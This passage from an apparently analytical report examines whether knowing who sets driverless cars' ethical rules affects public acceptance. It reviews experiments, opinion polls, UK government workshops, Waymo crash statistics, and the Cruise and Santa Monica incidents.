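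Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested the effect of explanations on 39 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator. While the car drove, a voice explained its actions. The detailed version named the road user involved, such as a cyclist who had stopped in the car's lane. The vague version left such details out, which also hid any mistakes the software had made in recognising what was on the road, such as taking a van for a bus. The researchers compared the vague version with two detailed ones, one that revealed few mistakes and one that revealed many.

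Participants felt less safe and more anxious when the detailed explanations revealed many mistakes than when they revealed few. The level of detail alone had no significant effect on how safe they felt, so the content of the explanation made the difference. Mistaking a van for a bus may not change how the car should drive, but a passenger cannot easily tell a harmless mistake from a dangerous one. Omeiza and colleagues point out that developers and remote operators need to know about such errors even if passengers would rather not.

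The experiment had 39 participants, only two of whom had experienced an automated drive before, so it cannot estimate these effects precisely. The voice also explained only individual manoeuvres, such as stopping for a red light, and never the principle behind them. A passenger could therefore understand every announcement without learning how the car divides risk between her and a cyclist.

Transparency had a more favourable effect in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), which tested a scale for how transparent a robot seems to people. Participants' moral trust in the robot was 0.38 standard deviations higher when it was highly transparent. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the high-transparency group would trust the robot more than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest, and people have less reason to fear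 what they learn about a robot that does not carry passengers through traffic.

### Explaining a safety standard

The British government has come closer to explaining a rule for driverless cars. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert and discussed traffic scenarios. Before and after, they answered a survey about whether a "careful and competent" human driver was a reasonable safety benchmark for automated vehicles.

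| Is it a reasonable benchmark? | Before (87 answers) | After (84 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the change came because fewer people were unsure. Many participants had found the phrase vague, and some took it to mean an average driver. They accepted the benchmark once they understood it was higher than that. In this case, better understanding probably did lead to more agreement.

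The size of the effect is uncertain because the workshops had no control group. Participants also saw a graph that presented the benchmark as a "golden standard", spent time with experts and heard one another's opinions, and any of these could have changed their answers. Explanation did not persuade everyone. After the discussion, one driver in Stirling said they had concluded that "careful and competent" was too vague and subjective to be reliable. The survey question was also about the standard itself, so the answers do not show whether people cared that the government had chosen it.

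Information about safety can increase support without explaining any rule. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports surveys by DG Cities, one of the firms that carried out the workshops. In February 2025, the share of people who would support the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled if the vehicles would reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10%, compared with no change.

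People may also underestimate the benefit of such a promise. In an earlier DG Cities survey of 1,000 people, the average guess for the number killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023 was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. Someone who believed the average guess would expect a 10% reduction to spare about 1,140 people a year, rather than about 2,970. Suraci therefore suggests correcting the public's idea of how dangerous the roads are.

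Such a campaign would be informative and might well work. But a fleet could reduce casualties by 10% under either a utilitarian rule or a self-protective one, so the campaign would not teach people how the cars divide the remaining risk. According to DG Cities' *Is it possible to shift public opinion on automated cars?*, the surveys were part of a project that aimed partly to find out how to "develop public buy-in". The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, which also works on the safety standard, funded the project.

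### Labels and claims about character

A quicker way to reassure people is to give the technology a favourable label, such as "trustworthy AI". Some philosophers object to this phrase because they think trust makes sense only towards someone who can care about others or respond to moral reasons. They would call a machine reliable at most. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) tested whether the choice of word affects users.

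In one experiment, 478 people were randomly assigned to read a definition of either trustworthy AI or reliable AI. Both groups then judged three scenes about software that helps a human driver plan a route, park or steer. The scenes differed between the groups only in the label and related words. The label had no significant effect on whether people intended to use the technology, how much they blamed it when something went wrong, or how positive they felt about it. But the "trustworthy" group agreed more strongly that the technology would be easy to learn and that it cares about our well-being.

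The result on ease of learning could easily be chance. Its p-value was 0.048, just below the 5% threshold, and Dorsch and Deroy tested eight questions about acceptance one at a time. If the label had no effect and the answers were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The result on caring is stronger, with a p-value of 0.003, but participants had already read in the definition of trustworthy AI that such a system should care about ethical norms, so they may simply have repeated this.

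The design also leaves open whether the source of the definition mattered, because Dorsch and Deroy attributed both definitions to AI experts. The study had no group without a label, so both labels could have raised or lowered the intention to use the technology by the same amount.

A larger experiment in the United States in 2020 tested descriptions of character instead of labels. The researchers gave each of 939 people one of eight messages about a driverless car or its manufacturer. Half of the messages said that the car or company was transparent and cared about passengers' safety and the public interest, while the other half denied all this. The messages also varied in whether they described the car or company as competent.

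People who read about good character were more willing to adopt the cars (averaging 4.76, compared with 4.34) and more supportive of policies in favour of them (4.02, compared with 3.77, on a six-point scale). These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, explaining between 1% and 2% of the variation in people's answers. Good character helped about equally whether the message described the car or the company, while competence made a clear difference only when the message described the car.

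This is some of the best evidence that trust in the people behind a car affects both willingness to use it and support for a policy. It doesn't show whether praise raised acceptance or criticism lowered it, because nobody read a neutral message. The messages also called a company transparent without revealing anything about its rules. A company that kept every rule secret could make the same claim and, if believed, gain the same trust.

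### Changing who decides

*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) came closer to varying the decision-maker. In its first experiment, 529 people, mostly university students in Asia and Latin America, looked at crashes in which a driver had already chosen whom to hit. They rated each choice from one star (total disagreement) to five stars (total agreement). Some participants believed the driver was human, and others believed it was an AI. The two groups' average ratings differed by 0.1 stars, which was not statistically significant.

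The same people were less accepting of AI when Caro-Burnett and Kaneko asked about the general principle of letting such drivers make ethical decisions. They gave AI about 0.7 stars less than experienced human drivers. Part of this gap seems to reflect what people thought others would say. The gap was 0.8 stars with the plainest wording, but fell to about 0.4 when the researchers told people to ignore society's opinion and give their own. A test of the 2018 claim could therefore find that who makes the rules affects support for a policy but hardly affects how people judge what the car does.

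The second experiment varied the procedure for allowing cars to make ethical decisions. Its 563 participants, in Bolivia, India, Japan and the United States, all rated decisions by AI. Before they started, one group voted in a referendum on whether to allow cars to make such decisions. The vote was fake, and the result was always in favour. Another group read that the government had already allowed it, and could either accept the experts' judgement or disagree. A control group heard nothing about a referendum or a government decision. The table shows how far the other groups' average ratings differed from the control group's.

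| | Japan and the United States | Bolivia and India |
|---|---|---|
| Voted in a referendum | +0.28 stars | −0.22 stars |
| Heard that the government had decided | +0.05 stars | −0.15 stars |

The researchers calculated that all of these differences except the +0.05 were statistically significant. Across all four countries, however, the vote changed the ratings by less than 0.05 stars because the effects in the two pairs of countries nearly cancelled out, as in the invented example of the parliament and the manufacturer.

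Caro-Burnett and Kaneko attribute the pattern to the quality of political institutions, which they consider better in Japan and the United States. People who trust their government may welcome its involvement, while those who distrust it may be suspicious of anything it introduces. The explanation is plausible, but four countries are too few to establish it, since they also differ in wealth, traffic and experience with technology. The significance tests are also doubtful because they treat each of the four locations as one cluster of related answers, and tests with so few clusters tend to overstate significance.

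In Japan and the United States, even people who voted against letting cars make ethical decisions and lost rated their agreement with the car's choices 0.17 stars higher than the control group did. This fits the idea that a fair procedure can reconcile people to a result they opposed. But the losers were grouped by how they chose to vote, so they are not directly comparable with a control group that never voted. The experiment also falls short of the ideal test because participants learned how cars got permission to make ethical decisions, but not who wrote the rules or why. Nor do the ratings measure willingness to ride in the car or share the road with it.

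Researchers can also vary who vouches for the car's safety, instead of who makes a decision. In *Age Differences in the Influence of the Source and Content*, Best, Fraade-Blanar and Blumenthal analysed answers that 2,155 American adults gave in April 2020. Each person rated how safe driverless cars seemed in 20 imaginary situations. Each situation included thumbs up or down for the cars' safety, or no information, from each of eight sources, including crash rates, the federal government, state and local government, safety groups, friends and family, and the companies that make the technology. Because the sources often disagreed, the researchers could work out how much each one influenced the ratings.

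State and local government had the most influence, although people ranked it only sixth by preference. The companies came last in that ranking, and their statements also had little influence on the ratings. People may therefore be poor judges of whose statements influence them, which is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people whom they trust. One such survey, by DG Cities, found that only 30% of the British public would trust manufacturers to assess their own safety, as reported in TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*. It is also a reason to test whether knowing a rule's origin changes people's behaviour, and not just ask them whether it would.

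The sources in this study judged the cars' safety but had not written any rules, and the ratings do not show whether anyone would ride in the cars. Uber's self-driving division paid for the data collection, and two of the three researchers later went to work with Waymo. The researchers disclose both facts, and either company is unlikely to have wanted the finding that company statements had little influence.

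### When people dislike what they learn

Another American experiment found that a disclosure can raise one kind of trust and lower another. Researchers surveyed 1,412 people and asked some of them to imagine a law requiring vehicles to show a visible signal when driving themselves. Among Democrats, the signal raised trust in the government regulator by 0.21 points on a five-point scale but lowered trust in the technology by 0.27 points. Their comfort with the vehicles on public roads hardly changed. Among Republicans, who trusted the regulator less to begin with, the signal raised trust in the regulator by 0.90 points and comfort by 0.58 points, without significantly lowering trust in the technology.

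The researchers had predicted that some people would take the signal as a warning. The signal reveals only that software is driving, not where its rules come from. But the result shows that a single question about "trust" can be misleading, because a Democrat in this survey could have become both more confident in the regulator and less confident in the car.

Disclosing a rule can also provoke open opposition, as Mercedes found in 2016 when a representative said its cars would put their occupants first.

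Disclosing the origins of a rule can succeed even when it lowers acceptance, because it lets people decide using information they consider important. In the invented example, learning of the manufacturer's motive cut the share of people who would ride from 50% to 40%. The 10% who changed their minds would otherwise have accepted the car because they lacked that information. If a company responded by publishing the origins of its rules only when it expected the public to like them, publication would become a form of advertising.

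Disclosure should therefore be judged by how well it helps people distinguish rules whose origins they approve of from rules whose origins they do not, rather than by average acceptance. In the example, people would accept the parliament's rule and the manufacturer's equally often without information about their origins, but with that information the acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points.

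People can also refuse for poor reasons. A passenger who hears that her car has mistaken a van for a bus might decide to drive herself, which could be more dangerous. It may be reasonable to give such details to engineers and leave them out of announcements to passengers. The argument for withholding the origin of an ethical rule is weaker. An engineer knows better than a passenger whether a recognition error is harmless, but has no similar authority to tell her not to mind who decided how much risk she bears.

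Acceptance can rise for poor reasons too. The participants in Japan and the United States agreed more with the cars' decisions after a referendum in which nobody counted the votes. They were told this at the end of the experiment, but a company or ministry that cared only about acceptance could hold a consultation, ignore the answers and still gain acceptance. The ideal test should therefore include at least one origin that most participants will probably dislike. If acceptance rises even then, people are probably responding to being told something rather than to what they were told.

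## Opinion polls and public workshops

A good opinion poll represents a whole population, though it cannot isolate the effect of one piece of information as an experiment can. If many people need to know where the moral rules come from before they accept driverless cars, their answers should show some sign of it when pollsters ask what worries them.

### How many people accept the cars

Most people are reluctant to accept driverless cars, whether they are asked about safety, policy or ownership. YouGov questioned 1,112 American citizens between 1 and 5 May 2026 for *Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 29% would feel safe as a passenger in a driverless car, and 27% as a pedestrian in a city with such cars. While 31% would support allowing driverless taxis in their own town, 51% would oppose it. In an October 2025 poll reported in UPI's *Gallup*, only 19% of Americans said they would own or lease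 a driverless car.

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, and another 16% said they would be somewhat comfortable. The share who would be comfortable is 7% or 23%, depending on whether the second group is counted.

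Londoners are also wary. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,053 of them whether they supported or opposed driverless taxis in the city "in principle". The poll was for the Greater London Authority, which governs London, and its *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 29% were in favour and 42% against.

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compares attitudes in 29 countries. Researchers asked roughly 42,000 adults, "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?", on a scale from 0 to 10. On average across the countries, 57% answered between 0 and 3. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and those in the Philippines were the least comfortable. But differences between countries explain only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's opinion.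 The interviews took place between late 2022 and early 2026, so some answers are about four years old.

In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that the British were the most uncomfortable with them. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, adds that job losses were Britons' greatest fear. Jervis's title is an exaggeration, since YouGov compared only eight countries and the larger study of 29 countries did not include Britain.

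Much of the reluctance concerns how safe people think the cars are now. In YouGov's American poll, 65% thought it was currently safer to ride with an average human driver, and 7% thought the driverless car was safer. For 50 years from now, the figures were 34% and 30%. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars, but that they tend to expect them to become as safe as human-driven ones.

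In a YouGov poll of 1,000 British adults, 59% said they would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. Taken literally, this means that no explanation of the taxi's rules could make them comfortable. They may be overstating their resistance, because few people in Britain have had the chance to try a driverless taxi.

### What people worry about

Three polls asked about specific concerns. The GLA let Londoners choose up to three from a list. YouGov let Americans select as many disadvantages of driverless taxis as they liked. *Motorists back away from self-driving cars* (Visavadia, 2025) reports the third poll, a British survey by the insurance comparison site Quotezone, but doesn't give a sample size. The survey's percentages add up to about 100, so each person apparently named one main concern. A dash means the poll reported no such answer.

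| Concern | Londoners | Americans | Quotezone's respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected situations | 48% | 53% | – |
| Safety or collisions | 41% | – | nearly 25% |
| Technical failure | 39% | 59% | 18% |
| No human driver, help or control | 28% | 49% | 17% |
| Job losses | 25% | 59% | – |
| Hacking | 13% | – | 12% |
| Liability | – | 40% | 11% |
| Ethical dilemmas in emergencies | – | – | 10% |

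Neither the list of answers given to Londoners nor the one given to Americans included moral rules. Londoners could have picked "other", but only 1% did. This is weak evidence that few of them had moral rules in mind, since people tend to choose from the answers they are given and each Londoner had only three choices.

The 10% in Quotezone's poll do worry about crash dilemmas, and respondents who put safety first may worry about them too. But a dilemma is frightening no matter who wrote the rule for it. None of the three polls offered an answer such as "I don't know who decided how the car behaves".

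The table also shows how much a ranking depends on the question. Job losses ranked first among Britons and joint first among Americans in YouGov's comparison, but only sixth among Londoners. The polls differed in the populations they surveyed, the answers they listed and the number of answers they allowed. A taxi driver who opposes the cars because they threaten his job has no reason to change his mind when he learns who wrote their crash rules.

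Poll questions about control of driverless cars are more closely related to where the rules come from. In YouGov's American poll, 71% wanted more regulation of the cars and 6% wanted less. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans like the idea of driverless cars but want stronger safety standards and accountability from the companies. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, report that three in four of the 8,567 American adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport.

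Those three in four expressed a wish about who decides the rules, which is one part of where the rules come from. But they did so by agreeing with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements when doing so has no consequences for them. Their answers do not show how many would refuse to ride in the cars, or oppose them, if their community had no say.

### Whether opinion is changing

Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to driverless cars. A trend is easiest to judge when a pollster has repeated a question. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) includes an earlier round of its question about Americans' enthusiasm. InsideEVs reports two rounds of a survey by the American Automobile Association (AAA), and Highways News' *Survey suggests fivefold increase in Londoners feeling "very safe"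 in driverless cars* covers how Londoners feel about being a passenger on a main road. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) tracks American vehicle owners, 2,898 of whom responded in April 2026.

| What the pollster measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Americans enthusiastic about driverless cars | 26% (March 2025) | 32% (May 2026) |
| Americans who trust the cars (AAA) | 9% | 13% (a year later) |
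| Londoners who would feel "very safe" | 2% (2020) | 10% (2024) |
| Londoners who would feel "very unsafe" | 23% (2020) | 26% (2024) |
| Vehicle owners who can identify full automation | 43% (2024) | 58% (2026) |
| Vehicle owners' confidence, out of 100 | 39 (2024) | 39 (2026) |

The 6-point rise in enthusiasm is barely larger than chance could produce, since each poll has a margin of error of about 4 points and the difference between them has a margin of about 5.6. In London, the fivefold increase reported in the headline is real, but the share who would feel very unsafe also grew slightly, so opinion there seems to have become more divided as well as more favourable.

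The AAA's figures are not good evidence of a trend, because its two surveys probably offered different answers. In the poll that opened the 2017 commentary behind the Moral Machine team's claim, 78% of Americans were afraid of the cars and 19% were willing to trust them. In the later survey, of 888 people, 61% were afraid and 13% were trusting. Both fear and trust appear to have fallen, but 26% were now unsure, while the earlier figures leave room for only 3%.

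JD Power's results bear most directly on whether understanding leads to acceptance. The share of owners who correctly identified full automation rose by 15 percentage points in two years, but confidence, a score based on comfort with the cars and interest in buying one, did not change. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked with JD Power, concludes that besides public education, the cars need things such as transparent performance data and clear accountability. But the owners had learned only what a driverless car is, not how it divides risk, and without that knowledge their confidence might have fallen.

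### People who have ridden in one

Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort. Among Americans who had ridden in a driverless car, 72% would feel comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. Bishop reports a similar gap in the Pew survey, where 40% of past riders and 5% of everyone else would be extremely or very comfortable.

The gap could appear even if no ride changed anyone's mind, because people who are already comfortable with the cars may be more likely to try one. Suppose that 25 of 100 people are comfortable from the start, and that 5 of them try a ride, compared with 2 of the other 75. Five of the 7 riders (71%) are then comfortable, compared with 20 of the 93 others (22%), which almost exactly matches the survey.

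Riders already differed from other people before their first ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 12.8% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over, and riding was much more common among people with graduate degrees. Younger adults and people with graduate degrees also tend to be more comfortable with the cars. To find out whether riding itself makes people more comfortable, researchers would have to question the same people before and after their first ride.

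Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because people who live near the cars see them whether or not they choose to ride. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports more acceptance in cities where Waymo operates, but companies choose which cities to enter and may prefer those that welcome them. Doubts also persist where the cars operate. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 people surveyed in Los Angeles County were still sceptical about safety, and only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi.

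If rides reassure people, they do so without teaching them where the rules come from. A passenger sees the car brake for a pedestrian and arrives safely, but doesn't learn who set the distance it keeps from cyclists. But people who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely as those who hadn't to want communities to have a say, so the wish for public control doesn't seem to come only from unfamiliarity.

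### What people said in the British workshops

Poll respondents answer within minutes, often about something they have hardly considered. The British government's six workshops on the "careful and competent" standard gave people longer. The Department for Transport's web page *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that such deliberative research gives participants time to learn about a topic and discuss trade-offs before they form a view. The research report is dated March 2026 and appeared on that page in June.

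The organisers held two workshops in each of three places, one for drivers and one for non-drivers. They chose Leicester as a large city, Stirling as a smaller one, and Acle and its surrounding villages in Norfolk as a rural area. Fifteen drivers took part in each place. Fourteen non-drivers took part in both Leicester and Stirling, but only 11 did in Norfolk, where the journey to the venue in Norwich put some people off.

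Drivers and non-drivers saw today's roads differently. Most drivers thought that most motorists were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described frequent crashes and impatient motorists. Casualty figures mostly strengthened what people already believed, although some non-drivers in Norfolk changed their answer from yes to no after seeing them.

This disagreement affects how people understand the standard. Someone who considers most drivers careful and competent may think it means average driving. The workshops cleared up this misunderstanding, and support for the benchmark almost doubled during them. The share of participants who thought the same standard could apply to people and automated vehicles also rose, from 55% to 89%. The sample does not represent the country, according to the Department for Transport's report, so these percentages describe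 only the participants' views.

Accepting the standard also did not make everyone willing to ride. When the organisers asked about an automated bus, most drivers in Stirling wanted to see more data before trying it. Several non-drivers in Norfolk said they would use one, partly because they believed somebody would have tested it thoroughly. They may also have had more to gain, since public transport in their area is poor.

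### Who should set the standard and who should check it

Participants thought the government should set the standard. Nobody suggested leaving it to the companies, and people often objected, unprompted, to manufacturers' involvement. The government had commissioned the workshops to discuss its own benchmark, which may have made its role seem natural, but that would not explain the hostility to companies. One driver in Leicester expected companies to start with an excellent service "to get people hooked" and then let standards slip.

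After the workshops, participants chose the one type of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle is safe.

| Type of information | People who chose it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world safety outcomes | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Clear explanation of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
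| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

Nearly six times as many people chose certification as chose an explanation, but each person could choose only one answer, so this doesn't mean that they found explanations useless. Non-drivers in Norfolk considered plain accounts of how the cars handle unusual situations essential to trust, and those in Leicester wanted the car to tell passengers what it was doing. But an explanation from a company people distrusted would not settle whether the car was safe.

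DG Cities' *Waymo's 2026 launch is making headlines* quotes Ed Houghton, who co-wrote the workshop report, as saying that the public demands transparency from operators, particularly about safety and when something goes wrong. Participants asked for all the evidence, including videos and records of malfunctions. Many admitted they might not look at all of it but said its availability built trust. This is reasonable because journalists and safety groups can read the data for them, and a company will find it harder to hide a problem when it knows they will.

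### Moral rules under other names

The workshops produced long lists of what people expect from an automated vehicle. Drivers in Leicester included the ability to "manage moral decisions" but did not say how the vehicle should do so. The other groups' lists do not explicitly mention moral decisions. Since the organisers had asked about safety, this omission is only weak evidence about whether people would care if someone raised the subject.

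The lists nevertheless contain many ethical rules in the ordinary sense. Some drivers in Leicester wanted to add "considerate" to "careful and competent". Non-drivers in Stirling worried about cars passing too close to cyclists. In Norfolk, drivers thought a car should cross road markings when safety required it, while the non-drivers' list included both strict obedience to the Highway Code and an exception for avoiding an accident. A poll that offers only "ethical dilemmas in emergencies" would miss these disagreements about how a car should treat other people and when it may break a rule.

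The Ethical Roads project asks communities how driverless cars should behave. Residents could consider, for example, whether a car should wait behind a cyclist or cross a double line to pass, the kind of choice that Suryana and colleagues put to specialists. Residents who took part would know where the resulting rule came from because they had helped to write it. Other residents would still have to hear about the process and decide whether to trust it.

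### Understanding a rule and trusting the people who checked it

A passenger can be confident in a driverless car because she understands the rule it follows, or because she knows that a body she trusts has checked it. She might know that the car should leave cyclists 1.5 metres and still doubt that it always does. Or she might never have heard of the distance and rely entirely on the regulator's certificate. One non-driver in Stirling was ready to do this, and would accept whatever the government said about safety without looking for data.

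People in the workshops mostly asked for the second kind of confidence. They cared about who set the standard and who tested the cars, so part of a rule's origin mattered to them, but they showed much less interest in the rule's moral grounds. Some also expected to need less evidence as the cars became familiar. A non-driver in Leicester compared them with planes, which people trust because earlier generations have flown in them.

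A certificate can cover only what the inspector tests. In the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, a driverless car in either position could be certified as safer than human drivers for both cyclists and occupants. A cyclist could correctly trust that certificate, but she would not learn from it which position the car takes, and her risk is three times as high if the car stays in the middle.

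## What happened when driverless cars reached the streets

Driverless taxis now carry enough passengers to test the 2018 claim outside surveys and simulators. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026). In September 2026, it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026).

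California's regulator publishes some of the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 50% more than a year earlier. July and August were weaker, when the company was only starting to restore its suspended freeway service.

The fleet had driven more than 300 million miles by October, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). That is over five times the 56.7 million miles in the research that British officials cited, and about half of the 600 million that a fleet would have to drive without causing a death in the earlier calculation. Uber and the British company Wayve began London's first public autonomous rides only in September 2026, with drivers still on board, according to *Uber just launched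 the UK's first autonomous rides in London* (Lewis, 2026).

### Crash records compared with human drivers

The crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because American regulators long required companies to report almost any contact, even a scrape, while people leave many crashes unreported. To address this, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. About four fifths of the crashes they kept did not meet this test.

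Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that injured, or might have injured, someone in about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers in the same urban areas would have had about 203 over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The second and third columns of the table compare Waymo's crashes with the number expected at the human rate. The last column gives the reductions in injury crashes that Waymo calculated from 270 million miles to June 2026.

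| Crashes involving | Waymo's crashes in 50 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's own estimate for injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 64 | 203 | 82% fewer |
| A pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 93% fewer |
| A cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 86% fewer |
| A motorcyclist | 1 | 2.5 | 82% fewer |

The independent study has too few crashes with pedestrians and cyclists to show a difference from human drivers. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous to pedestrians as human drivers are, they would have had one such crash or none about 8% of the time. Waymo's researchers compared more injury crashes in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed study of the 56.7 million miles to January 2025, and found statistically significant reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

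Insurance claims avoid the problem of deciding what counts as a reportable crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the driving population and 90% fewer than newer cars with modern driver assistance. Waymo therefore compares favourably with human drivers by several methods. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can make the same calculation for them.

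Some of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had no one inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that caused an injury. The comparisons by Teoh and colleagues also leave out freeways, and the results vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

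Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the independent study of Waymo's crash rates a key milestone for earning public trust. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, reported the same findings, but its headline called the safety bar set by human drivers "way too low". Teoh and colleagues partly agree with that criticism, since a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a car safe.

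A driverless car's caution towards pedestrians may shift risk to drivers who follow it too closely. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Jang's data, which cover several companies, include about 12 of the more serious rear-end crashes in which a driverless car hit somebody else for every 100 in which another vehicle hit a driverless car. Abrupt braking could produce this pattern. But Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into human-driven ones, although the range of uncertainty just includes no difference.

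### What passengers could have known

Waymo publishes its crash data and methods, along with a paper on the criteria it uses to decide whether its software is ready. The company calls this "an unprecedented level of transparency within the autonomous driving industry". Passengers can learn from the crash data how often the cars are involved in injuries, but not how a car weighs their safety against a cyclist's, because different rules can produce similar crash rates.

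The estimate of 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians suggests that people on foot have gained a great deal, which should reassure anyone who expects the cars to sacrifice them to protect paying customers. But Waymo's announcement gives no separate figure for the cars' occupants, so readers cannot compare the two groups' gains.

Few passengers are likely to have studied where the cars' moral rules came from before they booked a taxi. If people would ride only once they understood this, Waymo could hardly have reached half a million trips a week. The strong form of the 2018 claim therefore seems false for willingness to ride. However, the trip count doesn't measure how many people ride, since a commuter who rides twice each workday adds ten trips a week. Passengers may also have assumed that a regulator had approved the rules, and some might stop riding if they learned that nobody had.

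Ridership figures don't measure whether bystanders accept driverless cars. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, and 47.9% of those miles, about 16 million, had no passenger on board. Pedestrians and cyclists shared the road with these cars although they hadn't booked a ride. A customer who distrusts Waymo can use another taxi, but a cyclist can avoid its cars only by taking another street.

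### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost the most public trust. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

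Cruise at first publicly emphasized the human driver who had caused the first collision and fled. Staff showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. They also met regulators the next day, and the two sides later disagreed about how much of the video the regulators had seen. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, preferring to let the video "speak for itself".

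California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, mainly because, it said, the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, for submitting incomplete reports, and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

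The case is good evidence that concealment can destroy a regulator's trust, but it is less clear how much of the damage came from concealment. The crash was horrifying, and the DMV might have suspended even a company that disclosed everything on the first day. Cruise also withheld information about what its car had done, not about who had chosen the car's rules.

The origin of one rule did matter, though. Moving out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, because a stopped car can cause another crash. The engineers who programmed the car to do this had not prepared it well enough for a person trapped underneath. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software and publicly explained the old behaviour in the recall filing, after someone had been hurt.

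### Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal body that investigates transport accidents, describes her getting out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and hurrying into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph in the opposite lane, braked but knocked her over. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

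Waymo contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash. It published its account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), on 28 January, the day NHTSA opened an investigation. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) reports that the wider public first heard of the crash then, and calls the delay "not an inherently offensive timeline".

Waymo said in its defence that its car slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, whereas a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its computer model. Because the energy of a collision depends on the square of the speed, a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph. Waymo (2022) had earlier described the modelled driver as never impaired or distracted, someone who "simply does not exist in the human population".

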